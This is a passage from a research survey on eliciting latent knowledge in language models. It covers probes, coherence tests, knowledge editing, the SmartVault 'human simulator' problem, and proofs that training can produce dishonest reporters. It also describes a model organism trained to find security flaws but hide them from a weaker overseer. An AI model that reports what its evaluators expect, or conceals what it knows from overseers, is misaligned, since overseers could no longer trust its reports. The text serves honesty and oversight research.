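Contrast pairs are useful even if the CCS loss isn't. Each pair holds the question fixed and changes only the answer, so comparing the two activations removes much of the variation between questions. The best method in Mallen and colleagues' study of quirky models also compared activations for the two possible answers, but unlike CCS, it learned from labelled examples.

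A researcher could also use an unsupervised method to find several consistent candidate directions, then use a few questions with known answers to discard those that track something other than truth. Canavan and colleagues tried combinations of this kind and found that they sometimes did better than either approach alone, but not reliably. The correct answers to the labelled questions must differ from the answers that alternatives such as popular opinion would give. Otherwise, a direction that tracks popular opinion would also survive.

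Finally, consistency checks can rule out a probe even on questions that nobody can answer. Researchers should use rules that the probe wasn't trained to satisfy. CCS, for example, trains a probe's readings for a statement and its negation to sum to 1, so that sum is no evidence that the model is coherent. Researchers can instead test whether the same probe's readings follow the rules for conjunctions and consequences.

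### Consequences of a claim

Many of a claim's consequences depend on other facts as well as on logical words like "not" and "and". For example, if vipers are vertebrates, they have brains, because all vertebrates do. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of consistency in small models, with about 100 million parameters. When a model correctly classified the first claim as true, it also classified the consequence correctly 85.6% of the time.

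The models were much less consistent when the inference ran backwards. A model that wrongly denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models followed this rule only 16.5% of the time. The forward and backward figures are both what one would expect from a model that treated the two questions as unrelated, got 85.6% of the consequences right and accepted 83.5% of the original claims. High agreement between related answers may therefore mean only that most of the answers are right, so the cases where the model makes a mistake are more informative.

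Hase and colleagues also changed the models' weights to correct one claim at a time. The models then answered correctly about a consequence of the corrected claim in 72% to 76% of cases, but in only 49% to 61% after ten corrections in a row. The corrections also changed many unrelated answers. On a dataset of facts about people, a correction left another fact about the same person intact less than half the time. The researchers then reversed each of 10,444 answers on a fact-checking dataset and recorded which others changed. The connections between answers looked essentially random, and one reversal in 20 made at least 211 correct answers wrong.

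Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the further changes that an edit requires its ripple effects. They proposed six tests, which might look like this for an edit that moves Australia's capital to Melbourne:

| Test | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Melbourne is now the capital of Australia, and Canberra isn't |
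| Facts about the new answer | The river through Australia's capital is now the Yarra |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The capital of the country that contains Uluru is now Melbourne |
| Other names | The capital of the Commonwealth of Australia is now Melbourne |
| Other items in a list | Adding one item leaves the rest in place (a country's capital has no such list) |
| Unrelated facts | Australia's currency doesn't change |

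Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions the model could answer before the edit. Methods that rewrite a model's weights still averaged 38% to 66% accuracy. In GPT-J, one method's accuracy on logical consequences was 54% for randomly chosen facts but 5.5% for facts about well-known subjects, which have more connections to other facts.

The best results came from leaving the weights unchanged and stating the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this scored 29 points higher than weight editing. The models could therefore work out many consequences of a new fact when it was in the prompt. Editing the weights had changed the answer to one question without connecting the new fact to the rest of what the model had learned.

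Ripple tests can't show that the original fact was equally isolated. At least 68% of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined were wrong or evasive answers that did not match the old fact, so the edit had often damaged something. Training on invented documents can also implant a fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a Llama model took on facts from such documents even though it rated many of them as obviously machine-written. A person who noticed this might have doubted the contents, although machine-written text can be true.

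Researchers can also test a fact the model has already learned, without changing it, by asking related questions. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) treats the answers as evidence in Bayes' rule. Suppose a model with a well-connected belief about Canberra answers each related question correctly with probability 0.9, and a model that has memorised a single sentence does so with probability 0.5. Each right answer then multiplies the odds of a connected belief by 1.8, and each wrong one divides them by 5. Five right answers would raise even odds to about 19 to 1, provided the questions are independent.

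### Coherent answers and coherent readings

The tests of entailment and ripple effects score a model's answers, and the best current models do well on several measures of this kind. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability. A prompt might describe a news source's track record and then, in separate calls, ask how likely its report is to be true, how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the report would be in each case. The answers should satisfy

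$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

If there is a 0.7 probability that the source is careful, and the report is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if not, the direct answer should be 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75. An answer of 0.80 would miss by 0.29 on the log-odds scale. GPT-6.1 Sol missed by 0.08 on average and Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.12, which is less than two percentage points. The other models missed by 0.15 to 0.37.

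Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate real incoherence from unstable answers. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average error of 0.26, but GLM's errors mostly averaged out across wordings and Gemini's didn't. In every model, answers with larger gaps were less accurate. This is partly unavoidable, because two answers that should be equal can't both be right if they differ.

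Results on other rules are mixed. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 never rated "A and B" as more probable than "A" in English, while Mistral Large did so 10% of the time. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86% of items in propositional logic but only 50% of those with nested negations.

Coherent answers don't settle whether a model holds latent knowledge, because they can still be wrong. A model that has adopted the swapped labels in the Canberra prompt would output "false" for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "true" for the negation. Those answers obey the negation rule whatever the middle layers represent. Readings of the internal representations, all taken at the same layer and under the same misleading prompt, therefore have to be coherent with each other.

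Incoherent answers don't settle whether a model has latent knowledge either. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) obtained probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B in two ways. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1. The sum was off by 0.293 when the probabilities came from the first word of the answer, but by only 0.122 when the model stated a number. The weights were the same, so at least part of the incoherence came from how the probabilities were obtained.

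Dies and colleagues measured how coherent internal readings are. In twelve open models, they probed pairs of statements and, for each pair, a conditional of the form "Given the second, the first". Their probes gave each statement and conditional a probability of being true, false or neither. A conditional counts as neither if its condition is false, so coherence requires, for example, that the conditional be no more likely to be true than the first statement. At most 0.21% of pairs met every such requirement exactly, but the typical change needed to make the readings coherent was small: 1.5 percentage points per probability for city locations, 5.2 for medical facts and 6.2 for definitions.

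These figures may overstate how coherent the models are. The probes for conditionals were trained on labels that already followed the rules, so an accurate probe would give nearly coherent readings whether or not the model combined the statements by those rules. Coherence is also easy when readings are close to 0 or 1, as they often are for simple facts. Potash avoided this problem by choosing questions whose right answers lay between 0.1 and 0.9. A similar study of internal readings would need claims whose readings are not close to 0 or 1.

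For the Canberra prompt, a researcher could keep the mislabelled examples and apply the probe at the middle layer to the original claim, its negation, the rival claim about Sydney, and a consequence such as "Australia's parliament meets in Canberra". The probe should not have been trained on negations or on Australia. If the negation and the rival claim also get high readings, the 0.9 probably reflects word association. If the readings consistently support Canberra while the outputs consistently contradict it, the model contains two coherent sets of answers, as the quirky models did. A researcher can't tell from coherence which set is the model's own view.

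## What counts as knowledge in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the ELK problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety. When a model contains two coherent sets of answers, ELK researchers want the set that reflects what the model has worked out about the world. They care most about facts that people can't check, where choosing the wrong set would go unnoticed.

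### The guarded diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with machinery so complicated that only an AI can operate it. Part of the AI is a predictor, which receives camera video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI takes those actions. The AI searches through many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people.

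Some action sequences would leave the camera showing a diamond after a thief had taken it, perhaps because someone had hacked the camera or put a fake on the pedestal. People who saw only the video would approve of these sequences. The predictor correctly forecast what the hacked camera would show, so it seems to have taken the hack into account. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

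The obvious approach is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence, but it may not stay honest on harder ones, because two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. Christiano and colleagues describe these reporters by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose arrows show which variables depend on which.

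A direct translator calculates the human's variables from the predictor's. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, and the human has a single variable for where the diamond is. The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". A human simulator uses only the actions and the video from the predictor to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

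Both reporters answer correctly whenever people can tell what happened, but they disagree when a theft leaves no sign that a person would recognise. If the people labelling the training data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats the human simulator as one example of a more general fault, in which the reporter computes answers itself instead of reading them from the predictor. Overpowered probes have the same fault. On this view, a direct translator is defined by how it gets its answers, so a reporter's accuracy on questions people can check can't show that it is a direct translator.

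### What "knows" means here

Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one until someone solves the problem. They use a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it would fail. To win, the breaker has to describe a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer even though people judge that the model knew better.

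To guide that judgement, they list seven features that together strongly suggest knowledge, though none is strictly necessary. The table applies them to a theft hidden by a hacked camera, and to the Canberra prompt with its mislabelled examples:

| Feature | Hidden theft | Canberra prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The question is unambiguously about something in the world | Yes | Doubtful, since the labels may have swapped meanings |
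| The two answers are very different | Yes | Yes |
| The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand | Yes, a working camera would show an empty pedestal | Yes, parliament meets in the capital |
| The model understands how people talk about the fact, and answers correctly when they can check | Assumed | Yes, if it labels such statements correctly without the bad examples |
| Success at the training task depends on the fact | Yes, when predicting ordinary video | Yes, when predicting text about Australia |
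| An internal feature reliably goes with the fact, and the model does better because of it | Assumed | Unknown without tests of robustness and use |
| The same feature also makes the model do better on this input | Clear for the hack, unclear for the theft | Only if the model uses the fact to choose its label |

The last feature is the most demanding, because it requires the model's output to be better, given the facts, than the same output would have been if the facts were different. In the hidden theft, the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond. That forecast would have been wrong if the thief had taken the diamond and nobody had hacked the camera, so the predictor probably represents the hack. But once the camera is showing false images, the forecast is correct whether or not the diamond is gone. The predictor might not infer what happened to the diamond unless a later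 prediction depends on it. "Is the camera showing what is really in the room?" is therefore a safer test question than "Is the diamond there?"

In the Canberra prompt, a language model does well if it predicts the next label, which the earlier examples suggest will be wrong. If the model recognises that the statement is true and therefore predicts "false", the fact about Canberra is helping it predict. If attention heads just copy "false" from statements that look similar, the fact plays no part in the prediction, and the prompt gives us no reason to say that the model knows it.

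### When the model's concepts differ from ours

*ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The predictor may have no variable for the diamond. It might instead represent atoms, or patterns that nobody has named, in which case its knowledge of the diamond would be some function of thousands of variables.

It is hard to say which functions should count. If the function can have any complexity, it could work out the diamond's location from the raw input, and the knowledge would belong to the function rather than the predictor. If the function has to be simple, a predictor with unfamiliar concepts might count as ignorant even though its forecasts depend on the diamond.

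Choosing the simplest reporter that fits the training data does not guarantee a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The people in the example see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. A human simulator needs only the rules the objects seem to follow, and the length of those rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler.

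Christiano and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by asking only for "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that already make sense to people and have unambiguous answers. For example, a model that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields should still say yes when asked whether a chair is the one that was there a minute ago. If someone had swapped the chair for a lookalike, answering that nothing had happened would be plainly wrong. By contrast, people who blame the flu on miasma, or bad air, might ask a model that represents viruses about miasma. Their concept is too vague for many of those questions to have a definite answer, so failing to answer them would not count against an elicitation method.

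Even the narrow version assumes some overlap between the two sets of concepts. *Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that both networks reflect the same underlying reality and that a map between them exists, but it also lists arbitrarily severe mismatches as a feature of hard cases. These claims are compatible if a mismatch only makes the map longer. But if nothing in the predictor corresponded to the diamond, the predictor would not know where the diamond was in any sense.

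### Representations that are not beliefs

A predictor with familiar concepts would still contain many representations that resemble a belief about the diamond. To predict a burglary, it might track what the thief thinks is in the vault, what the guard thinks, and what the police will conclude afterwards. In ordinary cases, all of these agree with the predictor's own estimate. The predictor might also combine estimates from several internal parts, one of which is right so often that a reporter could do well in training by reading that part alone. A reporter could learn to use any of these representations and give wrong answers only after training.

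Such a reporter finds a representation that the predictor really uses and translates it correctly, but the representation is of the guard's belief. A human simulator, by contrast, does its own reasoning. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on the human simulator, and a method that excluded it could still leave this problem. Checking for coherence can't solve it either, since the guard's beliefs may be coherent.

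The reporter may also infer too much. Suppose the predictor represents that the diamond was in the vault at noon and that nothing left the vault afterwards, but has no separate representation of the diamond being there at one o'clock. A reporter that says the diamond was there at one o'clock has to infer this itself, which seems fair. But if it drew long chains of conclusions that the predictor never used, its answers would no longer show what the predictor knew. Nobody has a precise rule for how much the reporter may infer.

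### A formal definition of honesty

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that an AI has beliefs and doesn't try to locate them inside it. It represents these beliefs as a causal model, which consists of variables, arrows showing which variables influence which, and probabilities. The true causal model is $\mathcal{M}^*$, and the AI's subjective one is $\mathcal{M}^A$. A variable is observable for someone if they have direct access to it when they make a decision, and latent otherwise.

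In the paper's main example, an AI receives weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Neither the AI nor its developers observe whether the sun was shining, so sunshine is latent for both. But the AI can infer sunshine from the measurements, because sunshine affects them.

An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is truthful if $Y$ really has that value. It is honest if no other value is more probable according to the AI's own model, given what the AI observes, $o$:

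$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat y \mid o) \quad \text{for every value } \hat y$$

Suppose the AI gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2. If the day was foggy, the answer "sunny" is honest but not truthful. The honest answer would be the same if the AI gave sunshine 0.99, so this definition of honesty ignores how confident the AI is, whereas a probe's reading is supposed to measure that confidence.

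Developers may be unable to use evidence even when they can see it. The paper describes a drone that sends its operator camera images and measurements from LiDAR, a laser sensor that maps its surroundings. The operator sees the LiDAR measurements as a meaningless cloud of points. The shapes of nearby objects are latent for both the operator and the AI, but the AI can infer them much better.

The paper proves that if a capable enough AI's observations determine the answer, and certain other conditions hold, the AI is honest exactly when it is truthful. Developers who always knew which answers were true could then reward honest answers by rewarding true ones.

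The definition assumes that $\mathcal{M}^*$ and $\mathcal{M}^A$ contain the same variables, which removes the mismatch of concepts that Christiano and colleagues consider the core of the problem. It makes clear what a solution should achieve once someone knows which internal state corresponds to sunshine, but not how to find that state.

### The impossibility theorem

The developers, or the system that evaluates answers for them, can reward only answers they judge correct. The paper uses the term "evaluation simulator" for an AI that always gives the answer the evaluator would judge correct. The human simulator is an example.

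The theorem assumes that the evaluator is never wrong during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. It also assumes that the training method does not favor any one of the AIs that perform optimally in training, so it might produce any of them. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

The proof compares two goals. Write $D$ for the AI's answer and $E$ for the evaluator's best guess:

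$$U = 1 \text{ if } D \text{ is the most probable value of } Y, \qquad \tilde U = 1 \text{ if } D = E$$

Each is 0 otherwise. The argument has four steps:

1. During training, the evaluator's best guess is always the most probable value, so the same answers are optimal for both goals.
2. Some possible AI pursues $\tilde U$ perfectly in every situation. In training, it is also optimal for $U$.
3. Because the training method is indifferent between AIs that are optimal in training, it may produce this one.
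4. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, this AI gives the evaluator's answer, although its own model favours another.

An engineer might label pieces of code as correct or faulty and make no mistakes. An AI trained on these labels could learn to predict whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

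A second theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally in training must be an evaluation simulator.

The first theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that dishonesty is possible, but not that it is likely, and it depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, whereas real training methods favour some solutions over others. The Game of Life example shows that this bias can favour the wrong reporter, but it might also favour the right one.

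In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to take advantage of how models generalise by telling a model during training how fallible its evaluator is, then telling it in use that the evaluator is strict. In one test, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right, and training partly rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. Their method cut the rate at which it accepted wrong answers from 48% to 22% on average, though it failed in three of nine training runs. This is encouraging, but the trained model could still be simulating a stricter evaluator. The Alignment Research Center raised this objection to similar proposals, because a model that simulates better and better evaluators may never reach the truth.

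#### Tests on activations

The paper's abstract limits the result to training feedback that depends only on the AI's behaviour. In the formal version, an AI is a mapping from situations to ways of answering, so its activations don't appear. Suppose developers tested a model's activations and rejected any model whose answers didn't match its own representation of the facts. Their method would no longer be indifferent between an honest AI and an evaluation simulator, so the theorem wouldn't apply. The paper suggests feedback from interpretability methods as future work.

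Looking at activations isn't enough by itself, though. A probe trained on statements that people have labelled has the same problem as the AI in the theorem, because a direction for truth and a direction for what people would say fit the labels equally well. The probes that recovered right answers from quirky models show that training on easy questions can find the right direction, but they don't show that it always will. To distinguish the two directions, a test has to use some property of the activations that differs between them.

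### Two worlds with the same picture

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds that look the same on camera. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, but a direct translator gives different answers.

Adding two worlds in which the camera shows an empty pedestal also separates both reporters from a context-insensitive prior, such as a fixed assumption that diamonds stay where people put them. The readings for "the diamond is in the vault" are invented:

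| World | Diamond | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | Diamond | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | Stolen | Diamond (hacked) | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C | Stolen | Empty pedestal | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| D | Safe | Empty pedestal (hacked) | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

If $r_A$ is the reading in world A, and so on, the effects of truth and of appearance are

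$$\text{truth} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_A - r_B) + (r_D - r_C)\big], \qquad \text{appearance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_A - r_D) + (r_B - r_C)\big]$$

For the direct translator, truth has an effect of about 0.94 and appearance about 0.02. For the human simulator, truth has no effect and appearance has an effect of 0.92. Neither affects the prior.

Comparing A with B works only if some of the predictor's inputs differ between them. If all its inputs were the same, the predictor couldn't distinguish the two worlds either, and an honest reading would be the same in both. In the SmartVault, the actions can differ. A sequence of actions might repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which corrupts the camera's data. People can see these accesses in the list of actions but don't realise what they do.

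#### Rewarding sensitivity

Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening, for example by rewarding answers that change when the predictor's internal state changes. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among the possibilities a person would consider consistent with the picture.

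Suppose a person who saw the picture in worlds A and B would put the chance of theft at 10%. The random reporter says "stolen" one time in ten. In 9% of pairs, it says "safe" for A and "stolen" for B, and in another 9% it says the reverse. Its answers vary, but averaged over many pairs, the truth has no effect on them. A reward for variation can't detect this, but a researcher who knows which world is which can measure whether the answers vary in the right direction.

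The difficulty with this test is that someone has to know the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool another, with the operator supplying the correct labels. This would expose a reporter that simulates the person being fooled. But a reporter could instead simulate someone who systematically checks for every trick a human operator might think of. That reporter would pass on all of the operator's tricks and fail when the AI found a trick based on physics that no human understands. A good result in world B therefore rules out a reporter that simulates one particular audience, but a reporter that simulates someone better informed might still pass.

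### The tests compared

The table shows how each kind of reading should do on the tests that researchers use for latent knowledge:

| Test | Direct translator | Human simulator | Context-insensitive prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading contains more than the question and visible evidence do | Passes, if appearances mislead | Fails | Fails |
| It is stable across wordings | Passes | Passes | Passes |
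| It is coherent with related readings in one situation | Passes | Passes | Can pass |
| It is coherent across many situations | Passes | Fails, unless training teaches it to look consistent | Can pass |
| It responds to evidence that people understand | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| It responds to evidence that people can't see or interpret | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Editing it changes what the model predicts about the diamond itself | Passes, if the edit reaches the right variable | Fails | Fails |

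These are ideal cases. A real direct translator could fail some tests because the predictor is unsure, or because a probe reads it badly.

#### Robustness

A human simulator answers reworded questions consistently, because rewording a question doesn't change what a person would conclude from a video. Agreement between reporters trained on different data is no better as a test, because human simulators would also agree with each other.

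A subtler test changes the world slightly instead of the wording. In one prize proposal, a robber puts up a screen showing a false picture of the room. The screen goes up faster in each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video and the camera doesn't record the movement. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers for the last visible attempt and the first invisible one, but a human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The proposal would penalise such jumps. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may not represent similar worlds in similar ways. If it stored its beliefs as sentences, inserting "not" would change its state only slightly but greatly change the world it described, so an honest reporter's answers would have to jump too.

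#### Coherence

What a person would believe is usually coherent, so the rules for negations and conjunctions don't expose a human simulator within a single situation, but comparing many situations can. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops the theft. Some of the vault's actions have a feature $X$ that helps to hack the camera. People can see $X$ but don't know what it does. When $X$ is present, the predictor gives hacking a probability of 49% and stopping the robber 1%, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People would give hacking and stopping the robber a probability of only 1% each.

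Whenever the diamond looks safe, a human simulator assigns equal probability to hacking and a safe diamond. Across all cases with $X$, it therefore reports hacking about 25% of the time and a safe diamond about 25% of the time, but almost never both together. If the two were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports hacking in 49% of cases, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as independence predicts.

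The human simulator infers causes from the picture, which produces a pattern in its answers that a researcher could look for without knowing what happened in any single case. But a reporter trained to pass this check could learn to adjust its answers to remove the pattern. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, but are less sure whether it would be easier to learn than honesty.

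#### Evidence

Showing a model a credible report that Australia's government has moved from Canberra to Melbourne distinguishes knowledge from a fixed prior, but not from a human simulator, which would change its answer too. A more basic limitation is that people already know the capital is Canberra, so a direct translator and a human simulator would give the same reading with or without the report. Common misconceptions are a slightly better test because they separate the truth from what typical people believe, though not from what experts believe.

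A test can distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator only if it uses evidence that the model can interpret but the person being simulated can't. For example, a researcher could take the diamond out of the room, replay the old camera image and let the drone's LiDAR record the change. A direct translator's reading for the diamond's presence should fall, but a human simulator's should stay high because the person it simulates can't interpret the LiDAR points. The researcher knows the right answer because they moved the diamond.

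The closest existing experiment for language models may be that of Balcells and colleagues, who gave models 20,000 letters from a random process and recovered the probabilities of its hidden states. A formula gives the correct probabilities, but hardly anyone could estimate them by reading the letters, so the recovered values can't have come from simulating an ordinary reader. This is good evidence that models can represent things people would miss, though it concerns an artificial process rather than a fact about the world that someone might want to hide.

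#### Causal use

A predictor uses its representation of what people believe as well as its representation of what is true, so showing that it uses a representation doesn't establish which of the two has been found. For example, a careful robber might steal the diamond only if nobody will notice, so changing the predictor's estimate of what the guard will believe could change whether it predicts a theft. The test needs an outcome that depends on the diamond but not on what anyone believes about it.

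If the camera in world B will restart an hour after the reporter's video ends, the predictor should forecast false images of the diamond until the restart and an empty pedestal afterwards. A researcher then edits the representation behind the reading from "stolen" to "safe". If that representation is of the diamond itself, the forecast after the restart should change to show the diamond, and the false images before it should stay the same. If the edit changes only the images that a human simulator relies on, there is no reason to expect a change after the restart. An edit to the guard's belief might change what the guard does, but it wouldn't put the diamond back. A general prior in favour of diamonds might put one in every forecast, so the researcher should also check forecasts for vaults that never held one.

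A similar prize-winning proposal makes the smallest change to the predictor that reverses the reporter's answer, reruns the later computation, and asks people whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that monitors one part of the computation as a signal. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a description of an imaginary situation and answers as a person would if told to imagine it. The smallest change that reverses the answer is then a change to the signal, and all the reporter's answers are consistent with one another. Checking the predictor's own forecast is harder to fool, because altering a signal does not necessarily add a diamond to the predicted image.

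A negative result would still be hard to interpret. The predictor might keep a list of claims about the world and store the diamond's location at a different place in the list each time. No fixed edit would then change that entry, even though the predictor knew where the diamond was.

### What an experimental model must still know

To find out whether these tests work, researchers need models that have knowledge but withhold it. If training a model to withhold answers also destroys its ability to find them, no test could recover them, and a failed test would not be evidence against the method. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) use "retention" to mean that a model keeps this ability.

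In one experiment, researchers trained a model to look for security flaws in code but report only those a weaker model would find. The weaker model stands in for a human overseer. On a test set of hard flaws, the weaker model found 8%, and the stronger model found 71% before this training. After training, the stronger model reported none of the hard flaws in response to a simple request, but still reported 93% of the easy ones.

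Retention is the share of attempts on hard flaws in which the model's hidden written reasoning contains the correct answer. Finke and colleagues measured it by giving another language model the reasoning and the correct answer, and asking whether the reasoning contained that answer. Retention was about the same after training as before, within the margin of error. The trained model therefore found the flaws in the same attempts in which it concealed them, which is stronger evidence that it knew about them than finding them in other attempts would be.

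The measure depends on the model writing its reasoning down, so a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. One comparison model used a separate classifier to recognise hard cases and answer "secure" automatically. It only partly met the retention standard, although Finke and colleagues say it clearly still knew how to find the flaws. They also expect future models to do this reasoning without writing it down. If a model does write its reasoning down, anyone allowed to read it can find the answer without a probe.

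Finke and colleagues' model resembles a human simulator in its answers, because it reports what a weaker overseer would find. Researchers could use the model to approximate worlds A and B by training a probe on code that the overseer judges correctly, then applying the probe to code with hard flaws. Every sample in the dataset contains a flaw, so they would need to add code without flaws. Otherwise, a probe that always answered "flawed" would get a perfect score.

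### Where ELK asks less than philosophers do, and where it asks more

In ELK, an honest reporter gives the model's best guess, which can be false or true only by luck, so the model doesn't need knowledge in the philosophical sense. Truth also doesn't have to be the standard of correctness for the model's internal states, though Hofweber and colleagues require this for belief. A predictor trained only to forecast video can know about the diamond in the sense relevant to ELK.

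ELK also doesn't require one representation of truth that works for every subject. Christiano and colleagues consider training a separate reporter for a single question, and a reporter that could only indicate whether the camera was showing the real room would already be very useful. ELK doesn't require beliefs to combine freely with one another, as Stich does, because an isolated state that affected only the predicted video could still contain the fact people need.

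ELK is more demanding in other ways. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards tolerate some errors, but Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works however training has shaped the model's internals, and they reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it clearly fails. A probe that was right about 99% of thefts would meet a high standard of accuracy, but the SmartVault searches for plans that look good, and it might find exactly the thefts that the probe gets wrong. The method must also need little more computation than training an ordinary model.

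The reporter's answer also has to be in terms that people understand. A reporter fails if it can't express what the predictor knows about the diamond, even though philosophers can grant that a frog knows something without being able to translate what it knows.

ELK requires a demanding form of Nozick's sensitivity, in which the reading must change when the diamond disappears even if everything a person can observe and understand stays the same. For a person watching the video, the hacked camera is like the deceiving demon in the usual objection to sensitivity. But the predictor has information the viewer lacks about how the camera came to show a diamond, and an ELK method has to make that information available to them.
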